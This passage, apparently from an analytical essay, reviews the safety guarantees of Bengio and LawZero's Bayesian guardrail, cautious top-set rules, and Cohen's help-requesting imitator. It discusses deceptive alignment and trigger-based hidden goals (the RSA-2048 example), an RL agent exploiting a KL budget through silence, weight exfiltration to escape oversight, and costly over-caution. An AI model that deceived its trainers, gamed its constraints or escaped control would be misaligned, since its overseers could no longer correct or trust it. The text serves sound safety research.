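The last term, dΨ, represents how rare dangerous patterns are, and it has to outweigh the other three. If each question is one dimension, a predictor's errors form an arrow that starts at the posterior. Predictors in the same band have arrows of roughly the same length that point in different directions. The number of dimensions, d, is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer. Each predictor gets a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly its errors match a particular harmful pattern, and a dangerous predictor is assumed to reach some minimum score on at least one pattern. If a predictor were chosen uniformly at random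 from the band, its chance of reaching that score on any given pattern would be at most e^(−dΨ).

N is the number of patterns that could cause the harm. Adding up their probabilities multiplies the bound by N, so log N appears in the exponent.

Real initialization doesn't choose predictors evenly, and K_μ corrects for this by measuring how much extra probability dangerous patterns receive. The paper suggests that starting with answers near 0.5 could help, since an untrained network would then rarely give a very low estimate of harm. But its guardrail withholds an answer only if releasing it appears to increase the risk. A network that estimates the risk at 0.5 whether or not the answer is released sees no increase, so any guardrail with a threshold above zero would let its answers through, and safety at that stage would come from the answers being useless.

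K(t) measures how far training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. Suppose one could see everything about a predictor that the optimizer responds to, including the size of its gradients, the curvature of the loss and the optimizer's internal state. This information could multiply the probability that the predictor is dangerous by at most e^K(t). That is a worst case, since training might not favour the predictors with the features that most strongly suggest danger. The bound also assumes that training changes the mix of predictors within a band only through these features.

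K(t) and ln N are expected to grow in proportion to m, the number of independent errors that the harm requires. m is expected to be far smaller than d, which would let dΨ dominate in high dimensions.

### The spherical case

The appendix works out Ψ for an idealized band in which the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, so that its tip lies somewhere on a sphere. The score is the share of the predictor's squared error that falls on the m dimensions relevant to harm. On average this share is m/d. The chance that it reaches some higher value v is at most

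exp[−(d/2) × (v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)))], where b = m/d.

With 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them relevant to harm, the average share is 0.01. If a predictor is dangerous only when its share reaches 0.1, the expression in the inner brackets is 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.144. Multiplying by 5,000 gives 722, and e^-722 is about 10^-314. The bound weakens quickly if a smaller share is enough to make a predictor dangerous.

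| Share of squared error needed for danger | Bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 10^-314 |
| 0.05 | about 10^-90 |
| 0.02 | about 3 × 10^-9 |
| 0.015 | about 0.004 |
| 0.01 or less | none |

The last row has no bound because an average predictor already has a share of 0.01. These figures also leave out the other three terms. If each of them equalled m, which is 100 here, they would add 300 to the exponent and multiply the bound by about 10^130. The bound in the first row would still be only about 10^-183, but the bound in the second would exceed 1 and so rule nothing out.

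The share needed for danger depends on how accurate the predictors in the band are. Suppose the harm requires a total squared error of 100 on the 100 relevant questions, or 1 on each. If the predictor's total squared error is 1,000, a tenth of it must fall on those questions, as in the first row. If the total is 10,000, an error of about 1 on every question, a hundredth is enough and the bound disappears. Once the total falls below 100, no predictor in the band can be dangerous. In this model, the bound is weakest early in training and becomes stronger as the predictor improves.

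This affects the main theorem too, because R_shell comes from the worst band, even if training leaves that band almost immediately. Appendix B avoids the problem by weighting each band's bound by the share of runs in that band at each step.

The spherical score also overstates the danger in some respects. It counts errors that make the guardrail too cautious as well as those that make it too lax. If all 100 errors had to be on the lax side, the dangerous fraction would fall by a further factor of about 10^30, because the signs of the errors are independent in this model. The score also ignores that a very inaccurate predictor may be useless for a harmful plan.

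Real bands may be far from spherical. If the errors that matter for harm barely change the loss, a band will contain many predictors that make them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Ψ can then collapse, and their general bound does not assume that all directions are equally likely.

### Testing the bound

LawZero's announcement describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under the paper's conditions. According to the paper, neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, but researchers could look for evidence against claims about them. They would sample many random initializations and do many independent training runs to see which loss bands the predictors fall into. They would then search narrow bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is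 small.

A search that found no dangerous predictors would show much less. If 1,000 independent runs produced none, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.3%. A million clean runs would lower that limit to about three in a million, still far above 10^-314. According to the paper, researchers would need an argument about the structure of the predictors or carefully calibrated sampling within each band to support a smaller figure.

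Sampling a low-loss band at initialization is especially hard, because random weights almost never perform like a trained network. The paper suggests borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at rare energy levels. It also suggests stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of training with added noise that could explore networks with similar loss. To label any network as dangerous, researchers would also have to estimate the posterior's predictions for its deployment, which they can't compute exactly either.

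Developers can set a stricter A_safe to reduce the risk that remains when a predictor is not dangerous, but this also puts more predictors in the dangerous category, which can raise R_shell.

K(t) may be easier to investigate. Researchers could choose a harmless pattern of errors as a stand-in for a dangerous one and collect predictors with similar loss. They could then test whether they can tell which predictors have the pattern from gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state. If they can do so reliably, K(t) could be large, and training might favour such patterns even though nobody had rewarded them.

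## The case for acting only when plausible hypotheses agree

Even a predictor that matches the posterior exactly reports only an average over theories, and an average can hide a correct warning. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose there are ten members, and only the one who is right expects a proposed action to cause harm. The average probability of harm is 0.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 allows the action. A guardrail that used the highest of the members' estimates would block it.

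The computer scientist Michael Cohen, Bengio and several co-authors therefore argue for a stricter rule than averaging. The AI keeps every plausible hypothesis, takes an action only if it is acceptable under all of them, and otherwise refuses or asks a person. With averaging, a hypothesis that understates a danger lowers the estimated risk in proportion to its weight. The stricter rule prevents such a hypothesis from getting a dangerous action approved, as long as the correct hypothesis is also in the set. But a hypothesis that overstates danger can block a safe action.

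The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design uses the averaged posterior instead of this rule. But it measures the change in the log-odds of harm, which can make it sensitive to unlikely theories. Suppose a theory with weight 0.001 predicts certain harm if the system releases an answer. If the risk is otherwise one in a million, releasing the answer raises the log-odds by 6.9, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks it. The same guardrail allows the answer if the risk is already 1%, because the log-odds then rise by only about 0.1.

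### The total error of an exact average

An exact average does have a finite-time guarantee. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory, and let μ(x) be the probability that this theory gives to a sequence of observations x. The Bayesian mixture gives x the probability ξ(x), which is the sum of every theory's probability for x times its prior weight. One term in that sum is w × μ(x), and no term is negative, so

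ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x), and therefore ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

Averaging the left side over the sequences that the true theory generates gives the KL divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the total expected KL error of the mixture's predictions is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is.

If each extra bit halves a theory's prior, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior weight of about 2^-1000. The bound is then 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats. Answering 0.01 when the true probability is 0.5 uses 1.61 nats, so the bound allows about 430 such errors. If harm is certain, the same answer uses 4.6 nats, and the bound allows about 150 errors. At 1.61 nats each, the fifty false approvals that the harmful project needed would use only 81 nats, which the bound allows if the true theory is at least 117 bits long.

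A total error of 693 nats is tiny when averaged over a million predictions, but the bound doesn't control when the errors happen. A false theory might agree with the truth about everything except the effects of one untried action. No observation counts against it until someone takes that action, so it keeps any advantage its prior gave it until the error matters.

### How an agent can exploit an average

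*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a second system searches for such gaps. It studies reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn reward. Developers often keep the agent close to a base model that imitates people, measuring the distance by KL divergence. They hope the penalty for moving away from the base model will outweigh any reward from behaviour people would never show.

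The paper proves that this constraint is weak if the base model is a Bayesian mixture. Any hypothesis about how the imitated people behave can be modified by adding a clause that they do whatever earns the most reward after some event E. If E has never happened, the old and new versions have made identical predictions, so the data can't separate them. If the clause takes 30 bits to write, the new version keeps at least 2^-30 of the old version's weight. The same is true of every hypothesis in the mixture. Once E happens, the agent can switch permanently to reward-seeking behaviour with a total divergence from the base model of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, even if no person would behave that way.

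More training data barely helps. It raises the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, but Cohen and colleagues show that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

An experiment tested for the effect in an agent trained on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early on, establishing a pattern of silence from the teacher. The student then stayed silent too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, and continuing the silence used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did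 this less consistently. A separate language model compared conversations and rated the original model's better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out. It doesn't test the whole theorem, since Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian mixture and the simplicity of silence did not come from its earning the most reward.

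### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy comes from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that learns from a human demonstrator while it acts, in a world that never resets. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. A model enters the "top set" if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

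In this invented example, α is 0.05 and there are two possible actions, A and B.

| Model | Posterior weight | Fraction of combined weight | In the top set? | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | No | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The imitator chooses A with probability 0.2, chooses B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.7. If model 3 is correct, the demonstrator chooses A with probability 0.2 when asked, so A happens with total probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. That is 1.7 times the probability of A if the demonstrator acted alone.

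The same calculation limits how much more likely any action can become. If the true model is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more than its true probability. If it asks with probability θ, the demonstrator's choices add at most θ times that probability, so the action becomes at most 1 + θ times as likely. An action the demonstrator would never take stays impossible. These factors multiply over a run, so if the probabilities of asking add up to at most 1, no event becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely, provided the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

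This makes the number of requests important for safety as well as convenience. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where w is now the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. They also prove that the true model stays in the top set at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w.

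The constants are very large. Suppose w is 0.01, there are two actions, and developers accept a 5% chance of losing the true model, which requires α = 0.0005. The bound on the sum is then about 4 × 10^13, so the imitator could ask at every step, for tens of trillions of steps, without exceeding it.

The paper's bound on how much more likely any event becomes also depends on these constants. For a run of 1,000 steps with the same figures, the bound falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than roughly 1 in 10^1,500,000. The bound is therefore useful for events that the demonstrator would essentially never cause, but of very little use for events that are merely rare.

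An imitator can perform far better than the theorem's bound suggests. In the paper's toy example, an imitator helps a travel agent recommend restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly depart from their tastes. It starts with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it requested help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients need recommendations on about three-eighths of the steps, so it requested help on roughly 4% of those steps. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10^50.

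### How requests depend on the prior

A better proof that narrowed the gap between bound and performance would not remove the problem. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the imitation paper, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case that no proof can avoid.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses and 100 decisions, and on each decision one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On 99 of the decisions, the one that disagrees is wrong, but on the other it is right and following the majority would cause a catastrophe. The AI can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to ask about nearly all of them. The number of requests therefore grows like 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, while the total error from averaging the hypotheses' predictions grows only like ln(1/w). If w is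 2^-1000, that means about 10^301 requests, compared with a total error of about 693 nats.

Cohen accepted the example but considered it unrealistic as a description of the whole learning process. Most false hypotheses would fail on ordinary observations, and if each observation eliminated about half of them, the true hypothesis would gain weight exponentially. The slow phase would begin only when the remaining rivals could predict well but went wrong at chosen moments. The important quantity then is the weight of the true hypothesis relative to those rivals.

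Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that depends on this comparison. Suppose misleading hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true one has at least δ. The AI answers a yes-or-no question only if the hypotheses on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, or if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise, it requests the answer. Each request eliminates about half the remaining weight at first, and at least one hypothesis later on. The total number of requests is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, so with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 the AI would need fewer than 20.

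Christiano agreed that this settles the question for deterministic demonstrators, but he thought ε/δ could well be 2^100 or more, which would mean at least 10^30 requests. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the ratio. It determines how long a person must keep answering requests before the AI can act alone, and therefore whether the approach is practical.

### A bound on the probability of harm

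Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to a guardrail. In the simpler of their two results, the observations are independent draws from one distribution, so the true theory eventually has more posterior weight than any rival. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm, and uses that theory's prediction.

Suppose the true theory has weight 0.5 and predicts harm with probability 0.2, while a rival has weight 0.3 and predicts harm with probability 0.9. Multiplying each weight by its prediction gives 0.10 and 0.27, so the guardrail uses the rival's 0.9, which is too high but safe. Once the true theory has the largest weight, a rival can have a higher product only by predicting more harm, so the estimate is never too low. Before then, it can be too low. If the true theory has weight 0.1 and predicts 0.9, while a rival has weight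 0.9 and predicts 0.2, the guardrail uses 0.2. The theorem shows that enough data will prevent this, but it gives no way to tell when there is enough.

The second result does not assume independent observations, and it holds from the first observation. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. A new observation z multiplies W by ξ(z)/μ(z), with both probabilities conditioned on everything seen so far. The average of this multiplier under the true theory is the sum of μ(z) × ξ(z)/μ(z) over the observations that theory allows. This simplifies to the sum of ξ(z), which is at most 1, so W never rises on average.

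By Ville's inequality, if a positive quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The paper compares W to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the stock had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, buying it and waiting for that price would be profitable on average.

If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01, W starts at 100. W has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, so the true theory's posterior weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005.

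No general proof can do much better. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, its only rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. In the 5% of cases where that observation occurs, the true theory's weight drops to about 0.0005 and stays there.

Developers can therefore set α just below 0.0005 and form a top set by the same rule as the imitator. With at least 95% probability, the set contains the true theory at all times. Whenever it does, the highest probability of harm predicted in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

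This guarantee covers every question at once because it depends on a single event, the survival of the true theory in the set. If the true theory survives, an agent that searches a billion possible actions can't find one whose risk an exact guardrail underestimates. By contrast, a guarantee that holds only on average over queries can fail if an agent seeks out the questions that a predictor gets wrong.

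The guarantee also helps with the faulty instrument that records harm. The correct theory's ten-bit handicap left it with a weight of about 0.001, so averaging over the theories allowed the disastrous action. With α below about 0.00005, the top set has at least a 95% chance of keeping the correct theory for as long as the instrument works, and the guardrail blocks the action. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the instrument as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any false records enter the data.

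### Testing the rule on a simulated bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Each episode offered ten options and lasted at most 25 steps. A hidden list of ten binary values, one of 1,024 possible lists, determined each option's average reward. The agent started out considering every list equally likely. If a reward exceeded a set threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The options with the highest average rewards were therefore the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety.

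The team ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. One guardrail used the average probability of an explosion, two used the cautious rules, and a fourth was given the true theory. Each blocked an action if its estimate exceeded a cutoff. With a small α, the top-set guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

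Averaging caused no explosions at low cutoffs, so the experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule works better in practice. The test also favoured averaging. The simulation drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the averaged probabilities were correct across episodes. The argument against averaging concerns cases where the true theory starts with too little weight, and this design excludes them.

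Even with an exact estimate of risk, someone still has to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.1, the cheating guardrail also allowed many explosions. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one within 25 steps would be about 93%.

A separate test measured how often the top-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. When α was large, this happened considerably more often than the theorem required. But the good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true risk of 0.5 the estimate was usually too low. To get a 95% guarantee from the theorem with 1,024 equally likely theories, α would have to be below about 0.00005.

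### When every hypothesis is wrong

All these results assume realizability, meaning that some hypothesis in the class is exactly correct. If none is, w is zero, ln(1/w) is infinite, and there is no true hypothesis to keep in the top set.

A weaker bound on total error still holds. If a theory has weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the theory gives it, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds the theory's by at most ln(1/w). The mixture therefore predicts people's observations well if some theory in the class does, but the theories still in the set may be wrong about harm.

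Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong with a fair coin and a prior that allows only two biased ones. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 0.6, the other gives it 0.4, and each starts with weight 0.5. The theories are equally far from the truth, so the log-odds between them follow a random walk with steps of 0.41. After 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about 100, which shifts the log-odds by about 40. The posterior then puts almost all its weight on one wrong theory. Given enough time, almost all the weight moves to the other, and it keeps switching forever.

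A top set doesn't solve this, because with α = 0.0005 it contains both theories only about 15% of the time after 10,000 tosses. If only one of them predicted some danger, the guardrail would usually either leave out that prediction or rely on it alone, depending on which theory the tosses happened to favor.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the imitation paper that realizability is infeasible in many settings. They suggest, but don't prove, that if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely causes some bad event, the imitator might rarely cause it too. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defends realizability by making the class of theories extremely broad. The theories may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific model. But expressing a model exactly may take many bits, and each bit halves its prior. Making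 the class broad enough to contain the truth can therefore make w too small for the bounds to be useful.

The hypotheses must also form a countable set, one that could in principle be listed. The possible biases of a coin are uncountable, since a bias can be any number between 0 and 1, and a smooth prior gives each exact value a weight of zero. In the *Bayesian Oracle* paper, Bengio and colleagues note that their proof of convergence fails for such sets and that determining which truths the posterior will converge to is a delicate problem. For models with a fixed number of smoothly varying parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem still guarantees convergence under further conditions, but a theory about the whole world is unlikely to have such a simple form.

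### The cost of caution

False alarms are as hard to refute as false reassurances. A false theory could copy a true theory with a posterior weight close to 1 and add a clause saying that one particular new action will be disastrous. If the clause takes ten bits, the false theory has a weight of about 0.001, and it keeps that weight until someone tries the action. A guardrail with α below 0.001 will include the false theory and block the action.

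The correct theory about the faulty instrument also had a weight of about 0.001. Both theories are ten bits longer than the leading one and fit the data equally well. No value of α admits the correct warning and excludes the false alarm, because the rule depends only on posterior weight.

The difficulty grows with the length of the true theory. If its prior weight is 2^-1000, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 2^-1004. The top set would then include false alarms up to about 1,000 bits long, which is long enough to describe how almost any new action could lead to disaster.

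Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while and then treating the posterior as a new prior. If the true model's weight had risen to 0.1, α could be 0.005, and the set would exclude most false alarms. But developers would have to estimate that weight without knowing which model is true, and the paper offers no general guidance for this. If they assumed 0.1 in the case of the faulty instrument, they would drop the correct theory.

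Bengio and colleagues' *Bayesian Oracle* paper lists over-caution as an open problem. One possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, since each safe demonstration refutes the theories that predicted disaster from it. This works for actions that people already know how to take safely, but an AI is most useful for actions that they don't yet know how to take safely.

Refusing to act can also do harm. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice and says that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. It could be risky for a system that helps run a hospital or a power grid. Christiano raised the possibility that many cautious systems would stop at the same moment because the same unfamiliar event made each system's hypotheses disagree.

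### Finding the plausible hypotheses

All the bounds so far assume an exact posterior, and approximation errors affect the cautious rule more than they affect an average. Leaving out a theory with weight 0.001 changes an averaged probability by at most about 0.001, but it can change the highest estimate in the set from 1 to 0. The rule therefore depends on unlikely theories, which contribute little to a predictor's average accuracy. Bengio and colleagues accept that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

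In the 2024 post that introduced the approach, Bengio proposed to search for these theories directly. A network would learn to generate hypotheses on the assumption that a given action causes harm, and the guardrail would check whether any of them was plausible enough to justify blocking the action. Finding none would be reassuring only to the extent that the search was good. A stronger alternative, which Bengio credited to his collaborator David Dalrymple, is for a network to prove mathematically that no sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts harm.

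Another option is to train several networks and treat them as the set of plausible hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on it without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant hypothesis. Networks trained on the same data by similar methods could all miss the same hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues also know of no practical way to approximate their cautious imitator. Christiano expects efficient learning methods to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so there would usually be no others to compare it with.

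## The case that the guarantees leave room for deception

In practice, developers would probably deploy one trained network, with no set of rival hypotheses to check it against. Sceptics argue that such a network could deceive people even if its training rewarded only accuracy. Some of their objections concern networks that don't fully match the posterior, while others apply even to a network that matches it exactly.

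### Goals inside a trained network

A theorem about an objective's minimum describes the best possible predictor, but training produces a different network that merely scored well on the training questions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this network might itself be an optimizer, searching through possible outputs for those that score well on some internal objective. Nobody chooses that objective, and it may differ from the one developers used in training. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

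In one example, an AI learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. They lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors.

A more worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a network with a goal other than the one training rewards does well in training because doing badly would lead training to change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and training can change its goal after each of the first two runs but not later. The agent reaches B only once if it goes there on the first run, because training then replaces its goal, but three times if it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest.

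This behaviour requires three things:

- The network has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
- It can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and it knows roughly what that objective is.
- It expects the selection to end.

A capable predictor of the kind LawZero proposes could easily have the knowledge that deceptive alignment requires. Its data would describe how developers train AI systems, and it would have to answer questions about the effects of releasing its own answers. It could also work out that a training run ends before deployment.

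Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent the lasting objective. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is most plausible when the training setup rewards planning across episodes, which training on a fixed dataset does not do. They also suggest that developers write the search procedure themselves and train the network only to predict, a partial remedy that resembles LawZero's scaffold. Training then favours good predictions even where a bad one would lead to a better outcome. But the training data still don't determine what the network will predict in unfamiliar situations.

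Bengio and colleagues' training objective, unlike most, covers even questions that come up only in deployment, so a hidden goal can affect the predictor's answers only while some loss remains.

In the discussion under Cohen's post about the cautious imitator, Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy debated whether testing could detect such a goal. Kosoy proposed training a predictor in synthetic worlds drawn from a simplicity prior and rewarding it for answering only when it can be confident. If it gets through 10,000 such worlds without a serious failure, the chance of a serious failure in the next world should be about 1 in 10,000.

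Hubinger replied that this works for random failures but not for a network that waits for a signal. The signal could be the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Anyone who sees the factors can check them by multiplying, but developers can't test the network with factors they haven't found.

Kosoy answered that the network could not recognize deployment if the real world were another draw from the prior used in training. Hubinger doubted that this could hold for any competitive system, since internet text would reveal the year and much else. They eventually agreed that the difficulty was the realizability assumption, which Hubinger considered unrealistic.

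LawZero's predictor is closer to the case that worried Hubinger, because it trains on dated records from the real world. Its objective could in principle cover a question that includes the factors of RSA-2048. But developers who don't know the factors can't write that question, and a question with the wrong factors has an impossible premise.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their main theorem counts every dangerous predictor, including any that contains an inner optimizer. The objection then applies to C_bad, which limits how far training can raise the share of dangerous predictors in a loss band. If internal search helps a network predict well, training will favour networks that contain it, and some of them may also have lasting goals. Dangerous predictors could then become more common in the low-loss bands even though training never rewarded predictions for their consequences.

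Bengio and colleagues expect any such link to be accidental and weak. Hubinger argued that it could be systematic, because almost any lasting goal would lead a network to behave well in training as a way to serve that goal. A network without a hidden goal has to encode the intended objective itself, which may take many more bits. Neither side has measured the effect.

By this reasoning, prediction should be a relatively favourable case, because its objective is simple. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues' *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls predictive models the easiest inner alignment problem the team knows of. The team considers language-model pretraining relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents and hopes that tools for inspecting networks can address the remaining risk. But this assessment applies to models that predict observations, such as text or camera images.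 LawZero's predictor must also assign probabilities to facts that nobody has observed, and that objective may be harder for a network to learn.

### Harms that need only one error

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) describes when good average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, a system may behave badly when conditions change, but developers can retrain it on the new data before the mistakes add up to much.

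Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the total number of decisions, and k the number that pass before training catches up with new data. Christiano's goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to be at most a constant times

ρ × k × √T.

The total shortfall is the sum of what each decision loses, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. For simple, bowl-shaped loss functions, standard results show that this sum grows only with √T. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

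Suppose ρ is $1, k is 100 and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the bound is $100,000, or ten cents per decision. Over 100 million, the bound per decision falls to one cent. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, however, the bound for the first million decisions would be $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy.

LawZero's design can make k very large, because only a later training run may learn from the effects of deployed answers. If a predictor answers a million questions a day and developers train a new one every six months, k is about 180 million.

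LawZero restricts its main safety claim to harms that require many or very large guardrail errors, so it doesn't rely on average performance alone. The table applies this restriction to five harms.

| Harm | Guardrail errors needed | Does the restriction allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gradually damages many users' mental health | Thousands, across many conversations | Yes |
| Slanted advice concentrates political or economic power in one actor | Many, across different topics | Yes |
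| A user obtains a working method for making a toxin | One | Only if the error must be very large |
| An AI agent copies its weights to an outside server with one command | One | Only if the error must be very large |
| Thousands of answers each add a small risk, which the guardrail estimates correctly | None | No |

The paper doesn't define a "very large" error, but a moderate one can be enough to get a dangerous action past a guardrail. If the posterior probability that an action causes catastrophe is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.05, underestimating that probability by slightly more than 0.05 lets the action through.

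Escape from human oversight, one of the paper's examples, can fall inside or outside the restriction depending on how it happens. Persuading operators to turn off monitoring may well take many slanted answers, but copying the weights could take only one approved command.

The number of errors needed to cause harm also depends on who is planning. The harmful project in the earlier example needed approval at fifty risky steps, but a capable agent might find a route with forty-nine harmless steps and one dangerous one. The guardrail would then have to fail only once, and the agent would do all the coordinating. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

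The cautious top-set rule that Cohen and Bengio favour suits these cases better because its guarantee covers each individual action, but it also blocks many safe ones.

Slow harms can be serious too. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people did not understand those steps, AI could still cause great damage, with things getting worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". LawZero's restriction is best suited to this kind of harm, provided that the posterior reflects the danger.

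### Strategic agents in the posterior

A predictor that matches the posterior exactly also reproduces any strategy the posterior contains. Christiano raised this possibility for the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. This prior covers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains Christiano's argument in detail.

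A short program can simulate a universe. Given enough time, intelligent beings might evolve there and realize that people in some other universe use the universal prior to make decisions. These beings could arrange for their program's output to match the data those people have seen so far. The program would gain weight with each correct prediction, and the beings could then slant a prediction when an important decision depended on it. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retells the argument with our own civilization in the beings' place.

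The slanted program matters only if it has enough weight, and shorter programs get more. Both it and the honest theory must describe a universe and specify where in it to read the data. Suppose the honest theory takes 500 bits to describe the laws of physics and 300 to locate the instrument that recorded the data. If the beings' universe also takes 500 bits but its output takes only 280 to locate, their program starts with about a million times as much weight. The beings might shorten their program by choosing the output location that is easiest to describe, whereas the honest theory has to locate the actual instrument. If their program were instead 20 bits longer than the honest theory, it would have about a millionth of the honest theory's weight and would hardly affect an average of the two.

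Researchers disagree about whether the beings could do this. Cohen objected that they wouldn't know which location anyone was reading, so their guesses could be no better than chance. Christiano replied that guessing at random is one of their options and that they would choose a better one if it existed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't use it or exactly simulate anyone who does.

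*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic, became more sympathetic to the argument. The universal prior does not account for the fact that any real predictor is physically part of the world it predicts, and Wyeth thinks this mistake could allow the kind of attack the argument describes. Wyeth still has many reservations. A commenter on the post noted that any real machine would have to use an approximation, and the argument may or may not apply to it.

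LawZero's prior also favours short descriptions, but it covers causal models of statements about the world, not programs that output raw data. Bengio and colleagues also require that the causal mechanisms governing the future already operated in the past. This excludes a theory in which the laws of nature change at midnight, but not one in which an agent has always followed the rule "cooperate until the stakes are high".

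Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because it has no objective concerning its own answers. If a theory with such an agent came to dominate the posterior, they expect developers to find it by asking the predictor to explain the data. They also expect the theory to make the guardrail more cautious, because it would predict the harm the agent would cause.

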